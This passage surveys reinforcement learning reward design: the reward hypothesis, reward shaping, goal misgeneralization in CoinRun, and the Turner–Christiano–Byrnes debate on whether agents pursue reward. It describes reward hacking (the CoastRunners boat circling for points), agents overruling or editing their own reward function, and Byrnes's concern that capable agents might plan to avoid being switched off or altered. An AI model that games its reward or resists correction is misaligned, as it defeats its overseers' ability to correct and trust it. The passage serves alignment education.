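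A reward function can also work in one environment and fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that even if a task can be expressed with a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to write a reward function that is sure to work.

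### When the reward hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows exactly when Sutton's reward hypothesis holds for a goal. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, the sequences of observations and actions an agent might experience, and over lotteries between histories. Markov rewards can express these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions.

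The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** For any two prospects, the goal favours one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** If the goal favours A over B and B over C, it favours A over C.
- **Independence:** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
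- **Continuity:** If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate must be exactly as good as the banana.

These four are enough to give every history a utility. A designer could then reward each step by the amount that it adds to the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward might require remembering everything that had happened. The fifth condition, which the paper calls temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes the need for memory. It amounts to requiring that

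$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is one experience, $h$ is whatever follows it, and $u$ is utility. The first experience adds a fixed amount and multiplies the utility of the rest by a discount factor between 0 and 1. It can therefore shrink the difference in utility between two continuations but never reverse which is better. The discount factor may vary from one experience to the next, so the theorem also covers tasks with episodes and tasks without discounting. The paper comes with a formalisation in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

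The lamp task violates the fifth condition. Pressing right for green is the better choice if Bob has already pressed left for red, and the worse choice if he has pressed right for red. The example with unreachable states conflicts with the theorem's underlying assumption that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories.

More ordinary goals can also violate independence. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. A fast route earns 10 with a safety score of -1, a slow route earns 1 with a score of 0, and a very slow route earns nothing with a score of 1. The slow route is better than the fast one, which breaks the limit. But a coin toss between the fast and the very slow route earns 5 on average and stays within the limit, while a toss between the slow and the very slow route earns only 0.5. Mixing the fast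 and slow routes each with the very slow one reverses the preference between them, which independence does not allow.

Avoiding risk causes a different problem. Suppose a coin flip first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1. An agent that always chooses 1 gets a total of 1.5 on average, but its total varies. An agent that chooses the opposite of what the flip gave it always gets a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average total, the second agent scores higher, but it has to remember the first result. Needing that memory violates the fifth condition, and the designer can fix this by adding the first result to the state.

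The theorem also holds when the designer sees more than the agent does and the program calculates the rewards from what the designer sees. So the limits on what rewards can express come from the structure of the goal rather than from how little a simple learner can perceive. But the theorem concerns only which behaviour the rewards rank highest. It doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn that behaviour, or still show it in a new environment.

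### One reward, many goals

The corridor's reward of 1 could mean that the designer wants the agent to reach the far end, keep going right or make the number 1 appear. All three goals lead to the same behaviour in training, and nothing in the table favours one over another. If the designer later started the agent in cell 5 and moved the reward to cell 0, the agent would move right, away from the reward, until enough unrewarded moves had changed its table entries.

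Labelled examples have the same weakness. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes an attempt to teach an AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the system's webcam, and a second person presses a button whenever there is a strawberry on the pedestal. The designers intend the button presses to identify strawberries, but the presses also fit "things from strawberry farms", "things that make the second person think of strawberries" and "whatever gets the button pressed". A plastic strawberry would satisfy the last two descriptions, and a small robot that ran over and pressed the button would satisfy the last one.

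More examples don't necessarily help, because people make mistakes. Suppose the second person slips and accidentally presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. This press fits a theory about what makes the button go down, but no theory about strawberries. The examples come from a chain of causes that runs from the farm to the strawberry, the person's eyes, their judgement and finally the button. Concepts from later in the chain fit the labels better, if the learner can represent them. Experiments would also mislead the learner, because if it pressed the button itself to test whether that counted, it would get a positive result.

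In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky describes a simpler form of the problem. The system receives only a pattern of pixels caused by a strawberry. If it learns that the goal is the pattern, it can succeed by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

The Arbital essay lists some possible remedies. The system could stay as close as possible to the examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could describe the possible meanings and ask the designers which one they meant. Or the designers could limit how complicated the system's concept of a strawberry can be, so that it can't include a model of the person who labels the examples. According to the essay, such a limit probably wouldn't hold for a very capable system, because the forbidden concept would still fit the examples best.

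A table of Q-values can't form a theory about the person with the button, so it won't go wrong in this way. But a simple agent can still learn to respond to the wrong thing. If every strawberry in training was red and nothing else was, a small network might learn to respond to red, and its rewards would not correct this.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. The level ends when the agent gets the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps.

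*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Similarly, agents trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from a failure of skill, such as dying or getting stuck, because the agent competently pursues something other than the designer's goal.

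The reward function correctly rewarded the agent for the coin and nothing else. But in training, a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have had the same value at every step of every level. Because an agent learns only from the rewards it receives, both reward functions would have led to the same updates and the same agent. That agent would have satisfied a designer who wanted it to reach the end. Something other than the reward, such as the network's structure or how easy each rule was to learn, must have determined which rule the agent learned.

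Success rates can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping or ducking at random, got it in 55.50%, because anything that runs through a level will bump into many of the coins. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it was looking for the coin. The paper suggests that the difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

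These numbers also show why goal misgeneralization is hard to define exactly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a definition from the original CoinRun researchers, under which a policy misgeneralizes if its behaviour is better explained by a goal than by no goal, and it earns little of the true reward. The definition makes the first condition precise but sets no threshold for the second, so whether 59% is a low score depends on what one compares it with.

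The designer can strongly influence what an agent learns by varying the training levels. In the 2021 experiments, agents went for the coin more often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over only the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. That much variation was apparently enough to make "run to the end" a worse rule than "get the coin".

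A few unusual levels may not be enough, though. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that ignores those coins but otherwise plays perfectly still gets 99.9% of the possible reward, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that if the levels that distinguish two goals are rare enough, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still come close to the highest average reward.

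The paper instead proposes training the agent to make its largest regret in any level as small as possible. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own return. An agent that ignores the coin has a regret of 1 in the unusual levels, so it scores badly however rare those levels are. The paper proves that agents trained close to this standard resist goal misgeneralization. The method requires a way to find the levels where the agent does worst, and at least one training level in which the two goals lead to different results, so it can't help if the designer never thought of moving the coin.

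### Whether agents come to pursue reward

The CoinRun agent pursued something that had always accompanied its reward. Some researchers expect that a more capable agent would pursue the reward itself. Alex Turner argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. For example, it would choose the reward that normally comes from eating pizza over the pizza.

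Turner's main example is an agent that puts rubbish in a bin while a person rewards it by pressing a button. When the reward arrives, the network has been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the tendencies that led it to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the agent finds out that pressing the button triggers these changes. Turner sees no reason why it would want to press the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. It might avoid the button, since pressing it would turn it into an agent that cares about buttons and neglects the rubbish.

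Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about many other things.

Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make rewarded actions more likely, though he suggests in the essay that its main lessons apply more widely. Later debate was about how far the argument extends.

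Convergence theorems guarantee that learners such as a Q-table end up with the best policy for their reward function under certain conditions, including that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A learner that met these conditions would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug that gave an enormous reward. Turner replies that no real agent explores like this, because one that tried everything would soon kill itself.

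The corridor example partly supports both sides. Suppose cell 0 also has a button that gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and the designer keeps it covered until training is over. After training with $N = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the entry for going right in cell 0 is 0.914, while the entry for the button is still 0. An agent that always picks the highest entry will never press the button. But if it tries a random action one time in 100, it will press the button after about 300 episodes on average. With a learning rate of 0.5, that single press raises the button's entry to 1, and from then on the agent presses it at the start of almost every episode. So a table learner acts as if it were pursuing reward, but only the rewards it has found by exploring.

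In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano argues that an agent that understands the world well will do better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Rewards never measure the task perfectly, so the two will sometimes differ, and training will favour the agent that pursues the reward. Christiano also considers the comparison with people weak evidence, because human brains do a lot besides learning from reward.

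Steve Byrnes replies that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion go together in the agent's early experience, it may come to want either or both. An agent that by then wants to complete the task, and is clever enough to understand its situation, might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes would still soften the essay's claim to say that such agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

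Wei Dai describes another route, in which an agent that can see its reward as an input may become curious about the number, notice that its own behaviour affects it and wonder whether to try to raise it. Training would then favour agents that decide to try. Quintin Pope objects that training can strengthen only what an agent tries, so it would not reinforce this decision in an agent that never makes it. The example of the button in the corridor involves the same question about exploration.

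Jacob Cannell points out that an agent that can foresee how a reward would change it can presumably foresee the reward too, and a sensible planner would seek it. Cannell suggests testing this with EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, and bets that it would take the reward. Turner answers that people learned to avoid vices by noticing what they led to, long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain.

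Byrnes explains in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a planning agent usually can't consult its reward function about a plan it hasn't carried out yet. Instead, it uses a learned estimate of value, which training has shaped to match past rewards. The estimate agrees with the reward function in familiar situations but may not in new ones, and the agent acts on the estimate. For example, many people avoid a highly addictive drug although taking it would feel rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicines such as naltrexone, and Byrnes describes this as editing their own reward function to agree with their values.

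That example is less reassuring for a designer than it sounds, because the agent has overruled the reward function that was supposed to guide it. It sounds reassuring because most people approve of avoiding addiction. Byrnes therefore isn't comforted by the idea that agents might not pursue reward. An agent can go wrong because the reward function rewards the wrong thing, as with the boat-race program that scored points without finishing the race, or because the agent has learned to value something else. If the value estimate favours a plan to change the reward function, the correction that normally follows a bad plan comes too late.

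The exchange consists mostly of arguments and thought experiments, so it doesn't settle what very capable agents would do. For simpler agents, Daniel Filan seems about right that trying new things in case they are good pushes an agent towards the highest reward in situations it knows how to reach and handle. The CoinRun agent, for example, did very well when the coin was in its usual place, but its rewards had never determined what it should do when the coin was elsewhere.

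Turner concludes that designers should ask what the agent learns from each reward instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise. Richard Ngo thinks this understates how useful the reward function is, because a designer who rewards lying can still expect a less honest agent, even though nobody knows exactly how rewards shape a network's internals. Turner agrees, and doubts only that anyone can predict the effect of subtler changes.

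Designers usually work by trial and error. As Byrnes describes it, they train the agent, see what it does, and if it does the wrong thing, change the reward or the environment and start again. Byrnes expects this to fail once agents can foresee that someone may switch them off or alter them, because they could then plan to avoid it. The corridor learner is a table of $2N$ numbers and can't foresee this, so its designer can keep changing the rewards until the behaviour is right.

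## Designing rewards for a limited learner

A reward of 1 at the far end of the corridor captures the designer's goal, but the learner has to wander until it gets there. If this is too slow, designers often add rewards along the way, which researchers call reward shaping. Animal trainers do this too. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes how to teach a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet on hearing "slippers", then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. A trainer who waited for the dog to bring the slippers by chance might never get to reward it.

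Large programs also benefit from added rewards. Mathewson recounts how OpenAI trained a program to play Dota, a video game for two teams of five, by rewarding a weighted combination of signals from the game that the developers thought led to winning. When they rewarded only wins and penalised only losses, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while partway through. But added rewards can also lead a program to learn the wrong behaviour. Sony's program for the racing game Gran Turismo received rewards for advancing around the track, and if an opponent was fast enough, it learned to follow that car, which earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. The developers had to add a reward for overtaking.

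The trainer can stop rewarding the dog for entering the closet once the dog does more than that. A reward function in a program usually keeps rewarding the early steps, so the agent can get more reward by repeating them than by finishing the task.

### A bonus that keeps the agent from finishing

Suppose the designer of the corridor pays 1 for every step to the right, in addition to the 1 for reaching the goal, and sets $\gamma$ to 0.9. From cell $N-1$, finishing is now worth 2. Stepping left and right forever is worth

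$$0 + \gamma + 0 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{0.9}{0.19} \approx 4.7$$

The best policy is therefore to walk to the last cell and pace there without entering the goal. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of behaviour that yields a net gain in reward.

The designer could try to make the goal more rewarding than the cycle by increasing the reward at the goal. That reward would have to rise from 1 to above 3.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and to about 49 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A higher $\gamma$ discounts future rewards less, so an endless series of small rewards has a larger total value.

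A simple learner does even worse than this calculation suggests. Suppose its table starts at zero, and it always picks the action with the highest entry, choosing at random between ties. The first time it steps left from cell 1 or any later cell, it lands in a cell where it has already learned to step right for a reward. The entry for left rises above zero, while the entry for right, which it hasn't tried in that cell, is still zero. From then on it always goes left in that cell, so it moves back and forth between that cell and the one before it and never gets further. With $N = 10$, it reaches the goal only if it happens to choose right on its first visit to each of nine cells, a 1 in 512 chance. With no bonus, the same learner would have reached the goal after 110 steps on average.

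Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and gives a smaller example in which every move has a reward of -1, a move in the right direction earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. Moving forward and back again then earns a net reward of 1, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

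OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the player raced. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

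The game's makers presumably put the targets there to make the race more fun for players, most of whom already know what a race is and want to win. The program had only the points to learn from. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback on its behaviour might have kept it from circling.

### Paying for changes in potential

The corridor bonus fails because it rewards steps to the right but doesn't penalize steps to the left. A penalty of 1 for each step left would fix it. But in a less regular environment, with many routes and random outcomes, a designer can't easily check every possible loop.

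Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem in any environment. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

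To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so it cancels (the sum is telescoping). The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the agent started, so no action can change it. If the task never ends and the potentials are limited in size, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. Shaping then lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. As Klassen notes, a nearly best policy also stays nearly best.

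If the task ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and it depends on where and when the agent finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent in a neighbouring state with a potential of 0 receives $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

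Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the extra reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem one step back, to the potentials of the states just before the end. Setting the potential of the final state to zero solves it. When the program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, the state the agent is in at that moment must also be given zero potential, though it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

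In the corridor with $N = 10$, a designer who wants to reward progress could let the potential of each cell be its number, except that cell 10, where the episode ends, has a potential of 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent gets an extra 0.9 for its first step right and an extra 0.1 for the step from cell 8 to cell 9. The last step brings the goal's reward of 1 and an extra $-9$, for a total of $-8$. This looks like a punishment for succeeding, but pacing is worse. From cell 9, a step left earns $-1.8$ and the step back earns 0.1, so pacing forever is worth

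$$\frac{-1.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1}{1 - 0.81} = -9$$

Finishing is therefore better by exactly 1, as it was before the designer added anything.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. A penalty for stepping left works in the corridor, but a designer has to check that it does. A designer who uses a potential only needs the check for final states.

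### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that these rewards do the same thing as filling in the table before training. Take one Q-learner that receives the extra rewards and another that doesn't, but whose entries for each state $s$ start out higher by $\Phi(s)$. If both go through the same experience, the second learner's error is

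$$r + \gamma\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right] = r + F(s,s') + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the first learner's table. The right-hand side is the first learner's error, so the two tables change by the same amounts and always differ by $\Phi$. Both actions in a state have the same $\Phi$ added to them, so the two learners also make the same choices, provided that they choose by comparing entries within a state. Nearly all the usual methods do.

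This is why a safe potential can still be a bad choice. Using the cell numbers as potentials has the same effect as starting both entries for cell 9 at 9, although finishing from there earns only 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for finishing falls from 9 to 5 the first time the agent finishes, while the entry for going left is still above 8. When the agent next reaches cell 9, it turns back, and it keeps moving back and forth near the end until these inflated values have come down. Potentials that are too low can be worse, because they have the same effect as the low starting values in Koenig and Simmons's analysis.

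The ideal potential of a state is its value under the best policy. In the corridor, that is $0.9^{9-k}$ for cell $k$. With this potential, every step right gives a reward of exactly 0, including the last one, where an extra $-1$ cancels the reward for the goal. Every step left gives a negative reward, so a learner that starts with a table of zeros tries going left at most once in each cell. It therefore reaches the goal for the first time within 29 steps and makes at most ten wrong moves in total.

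A designer who knows all these values already knows the way to the goal, but rough estimates of them can also help. Klassen describes one of Ng and colleagues' tests, in which an agent had to cross a square grid. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and each step gave a reward of −1. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 in one version and to half of that in another. Both versions sped up learning. In a harder test, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they based the potential on how many it already had.

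A programmer with access to the table can fill in the starting values directly. Shaping is more useful when the designer can't set the learner's values directly, as with an animal, or when there is no table. Wiewiora thinks it may also help an agent that represents its state poorly, because the potential can depend on details of the state that the agent doesn't perceive. But the guarantee is only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so a network that never gets close to that policy may well behave differently depending on the potential.

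### Rewards fitted to the agent's limits

Potential-based shaping leaves the designer's goal as it is and helps the agent towards it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, propose something bolder, which is to choose whatever reward makes the agent behave best, even if it expresses a different goal. They start with a particular agent $A$, a range of environments $E$ in which it might live, and a fitness function $F$ that scores its whole history $h$. The optimal reward function is

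$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

where $h$ is what happens when agent $A$ learns from the reward function $r$ in one of those environments. The agent never receives $F$. The best reward depends on $A$, so if the agent has a poor memory or learns slowly, the reward can make up for it.

The researchers tested the idea on a Q-learner in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating satisfies hunger for one step and adds 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst returns with a 10% chance on each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and ran agents for 75,000 steps. The best function gave a reward of 1.0 or 0.5 when the agent had just eaten, depending on whether it was thirsty. When the agent was hungry, the reward was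 $-0.01$ if it wasn't thirsty and $-0.05$ if it was.

Every reward function that did better than the best ones based on eating alone penalized thirst. But the penalty had to be about the right size, and 0.04 worked best. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents were rarely thirsty but also rarely ate.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gives another example. A simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but it can't see a worm until it is standing on it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked.

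The researchers searched for the best reward of the form

$$\beta_E\,e + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second term rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done lately. The search produced values of 0.147 for $\beta_E$ and 0.989 for $\beta_c$, which weight novelty far more heavily than eating.

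| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of the corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

When the bird's reward was the designer's own goal, it ate fewer than two worms on average and did far worse than chance. This is probably because it kept returning to where it had last found a worm, and no worm could appear there until it had eaten one somewhere else. With the other reward, it did about 65% as well as a bird that had the memory it lacked.

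Some of that success came from memory in the reward function. To calculate $c$, the program that delivers the rewards has to store when the bird last took each action. The bird benefits from this record without having to represent it, much as Bob did when a program tracked his lever presses.

In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped most when the bird could plan an intermediate number of steps. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, because that bird acted at random regardless of the rewards. It also couldn't help a bird that planned eight steps ahead, because eight steps were enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

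### Means treated as ends

Not being thirsty and checking a new corridor are means to an end, and rewarding them helped in these experiments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that rewarding means can also go very badly. Its example has three states. In the first, the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. In the second, the instrumental goal, the reward is $-1$, and the agent can stay or move on. The third, the terminal goal, gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

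Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1/98 and $M$ is 101. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 98 steps in the common state and one step in each of the other two. It earns $-1 + 101 = 100$ per round of 100 steps, an average of 1 per step. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns an average of $-1$ per step.

Now suppose the designer notices that the agent has to pass through the instrumental goal to get to the large reward, and raises the reward there from $-1$ to 1.1. A full round now earns 102.1, or 1.021 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.1 per step, so the agent stays there. An increase of 2.1, about one fiftieth of the main reward, has led to the worst possible result by the designer's real standard.

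Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that mix reward with value. A state's value here is how much more reward the agent can expect if it starts there. With these numbers, the value is 98 higher at the instrumental goal than in the common state, and 100 higher at the terminal goal. If the designer's reward function is a weighted average of the true reward and this value, a weight of 2.1% on value is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal. The same happens however small the weight is, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

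The ideal potential for shaping was also the value of each state, but potential-based shaping avoids the harm seen here because it rewards changes in value. In this example, without discounting, the agent would get an extra 98 for entering the instrumental goal, an extra 2 for moving on to the terminal goal, and $-100$ for returning to the common state, which add up to zero over a round. Staying at the instrumental goal would bring no extra reward, so the agent would still earn $-1$ per step.

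According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties make an environment sensitive to this mistake:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The corridor fits this description well. The agent can enter the goal only once per episode, but it can return to the cell next to the goal any number of times. Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for the three-state example, though, and leave a more general theorem to future work.

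Rewards learned from people can contain the same mistake. Many systems ask people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer, then fit a reward function to the answers. People tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. If the system treats their answers as judgements of only what happens in the clip, it will learn value instead of reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single moves in this way, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, the agent would then earn 98 per step at the instrumental goal and about 2 per step by moving on.

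*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which researchers trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from people's comparisons of clips. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to the first key, but the agent stalled at the top of it. The paper also describes a remedy that Van Roy and Marklund proposed in 2024, which is to assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and to learn both the rewards and the state values from people's choices.

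These results are consistent with the experiments with the bird. Sorg and colleagues chose their reward by training the bird on many candidates and counting worms, so a reward that made it stall would have scored poorly. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that finds the best policy for any reward. A reward for an intermediate step may therefore work well with a weak learner and fail once a better one discovers the loop. The reward needs retesting each time the designer improves the agent.

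### How people design rewards

Most designers work by trial and error rather than systematically searching thousands of reward functions. Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that 92% of 24 reinforcement learning experts had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how well trial and error works by asking experts to write reward functions for the food and water task that Singh and colleagues had used. By Knox's summary, 68% of the experts overfitted, meaning that they chose a reward function that suited the learning algorithm they were testing, but a different algorithm did worse with it than with another function they had tried. For example, a version of the deep Q-network averaged 138,092 points with the reward function that one participant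 tried first, but only 1,031 with the one that participant finally chose.

According to Singh and colleagues, the best reward depends on the agent. A reward that fits one particular learner is fine for a designer who will only ever use that learner, but it describes the task poorly and makes comparisons between algorithms misleading.

A more basic error was also common. Knox reports that 53% of the experts wrote reward functions whose best policies did badly in a harder version of the task, where the food was 15 steps from the water instead of 5. Even a perfect learner would have failed there with those rewards. The usual cause seems to be that people rated how good each situation was without adding up the rewards over time, as 83% of the experts did. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, $-0.35$ for being only thirsty and $-1$ for being both.

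This ordering gives the agent a reason never to eat, even though it looks sensible. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 per step. If it walks to the food and arrives before it gets thirsty, it can eat for about 10 steps on average, gaining 0.7 per step compared with staying by the water. It then has to walk back for 15 steps, hungry and thirsty, losing 1.3 per step. The trip gains about 7 and loses about 19.5, and on most trips the agent would get thirsty before it arrived.

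Published work contains similar errors. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from papers on self-driving cars. For nine of these functions, they could compare staying parked with driving well until a crash halfway to the destination. Seven of the nine gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher return. In a simplified example, a car gets 1 for each stretch of road it drives and $-1$ for a crash. A car that crashes after four stretches earns 3, while a parked car earns 0.

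Shaping was probably part of the reason. Thirteen of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used it, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane. They could describe eight of these in full, and none of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the true ones or used a method known to leave the best policy unchanged.

Knox recommends first writing a reward function that measures only outcomes, then putting any shaping in a separate function. The designer can plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return stays flat, the agent has probably found a way to collect shaping rewards without making progress on the task, as the boat did in the lagoon. This check takes almost no extra work for the corridor learner, because the true return is just the discounted reward for reaching the end.

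### Rewards designed by programs

Programs can do some of this work. The simplest method is Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, but it soon needs too much computation, because testing each reward function means training an agent from scratch. Devidze develops three alternatives. In the first, a teaching program that already has the best policy and its values calculates a reward function once, before training. The rewards must leave that policy optimal, speed up learning and be simple enough for people to interpret. In the second, the teacher also monitors the learner's current policy and adapts the rewards to it. In the third, there is no teacher, and the agent adjusts its own rewards as it learns, with bonuses for exploring.

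The first two methods need a teacher that has already solved the task, so they don't help a designer who doesn't know how to do it. They may suit a designer who has a solution in another form and wants to pass it on to a learner that can be taught only through rewards. The third method needs no solution, but the agent must still receive the designer's original rewards, because its own rewards are meant to help it earn them.

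In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system that uses a language model, GPT-4, to write reward functions in code for simulated robots. Eureka trained robots on several versions of the reward, gave GPT-4 the results and prompted it to improve the code. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study also revised their rewards after seeing what the agent did, but Eureka can try many more candidates.

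The language model can use its knowledge of what a drawer or a pen is, while the robot's learning algorithm gets only the resulting numbers. But a person still has to provide the measure of success that the system uses to compare candidate rewards. If that measure had been the CoastRunners score, the search would have favoured rewards that sent the boat to the lagoon.

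## Rewards as messages from a teacher

A person can watch the agent and give it each reward by hand, as dog trainers do, instead of writing a reward function in advance. Because the person already knows the task, this could reduce how much the agent has to explore. But the agent's learning rule has to suit how the person gives rewards, and people rarely give them the way Q-learning requires.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two theories of how people teach with rewards and punishments. In the first, the teacher arranges rewards so that the learner collects the most by doing the task. In the second, the teacher uses rewards and punishments to tell the learner whether what it just did was correct. A two-year-old who gets candy for using the toilet could conclude that toilets are a good source of candy,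 or that using the toilet is the right thing to do.

### Two ways to learn from the same praise

A reward-maximizing learner suits the first theory. It looks for the policy with the highest return, as the corridor learner does. The second theory needs a different kind, which Ho and colleagues call an action-signalling learner. It assumes that the teacher has a target policy $\pi^*$, with one correct action for each state, and it uses the feedback as evidence about which policy that is. By Bayes' rule,

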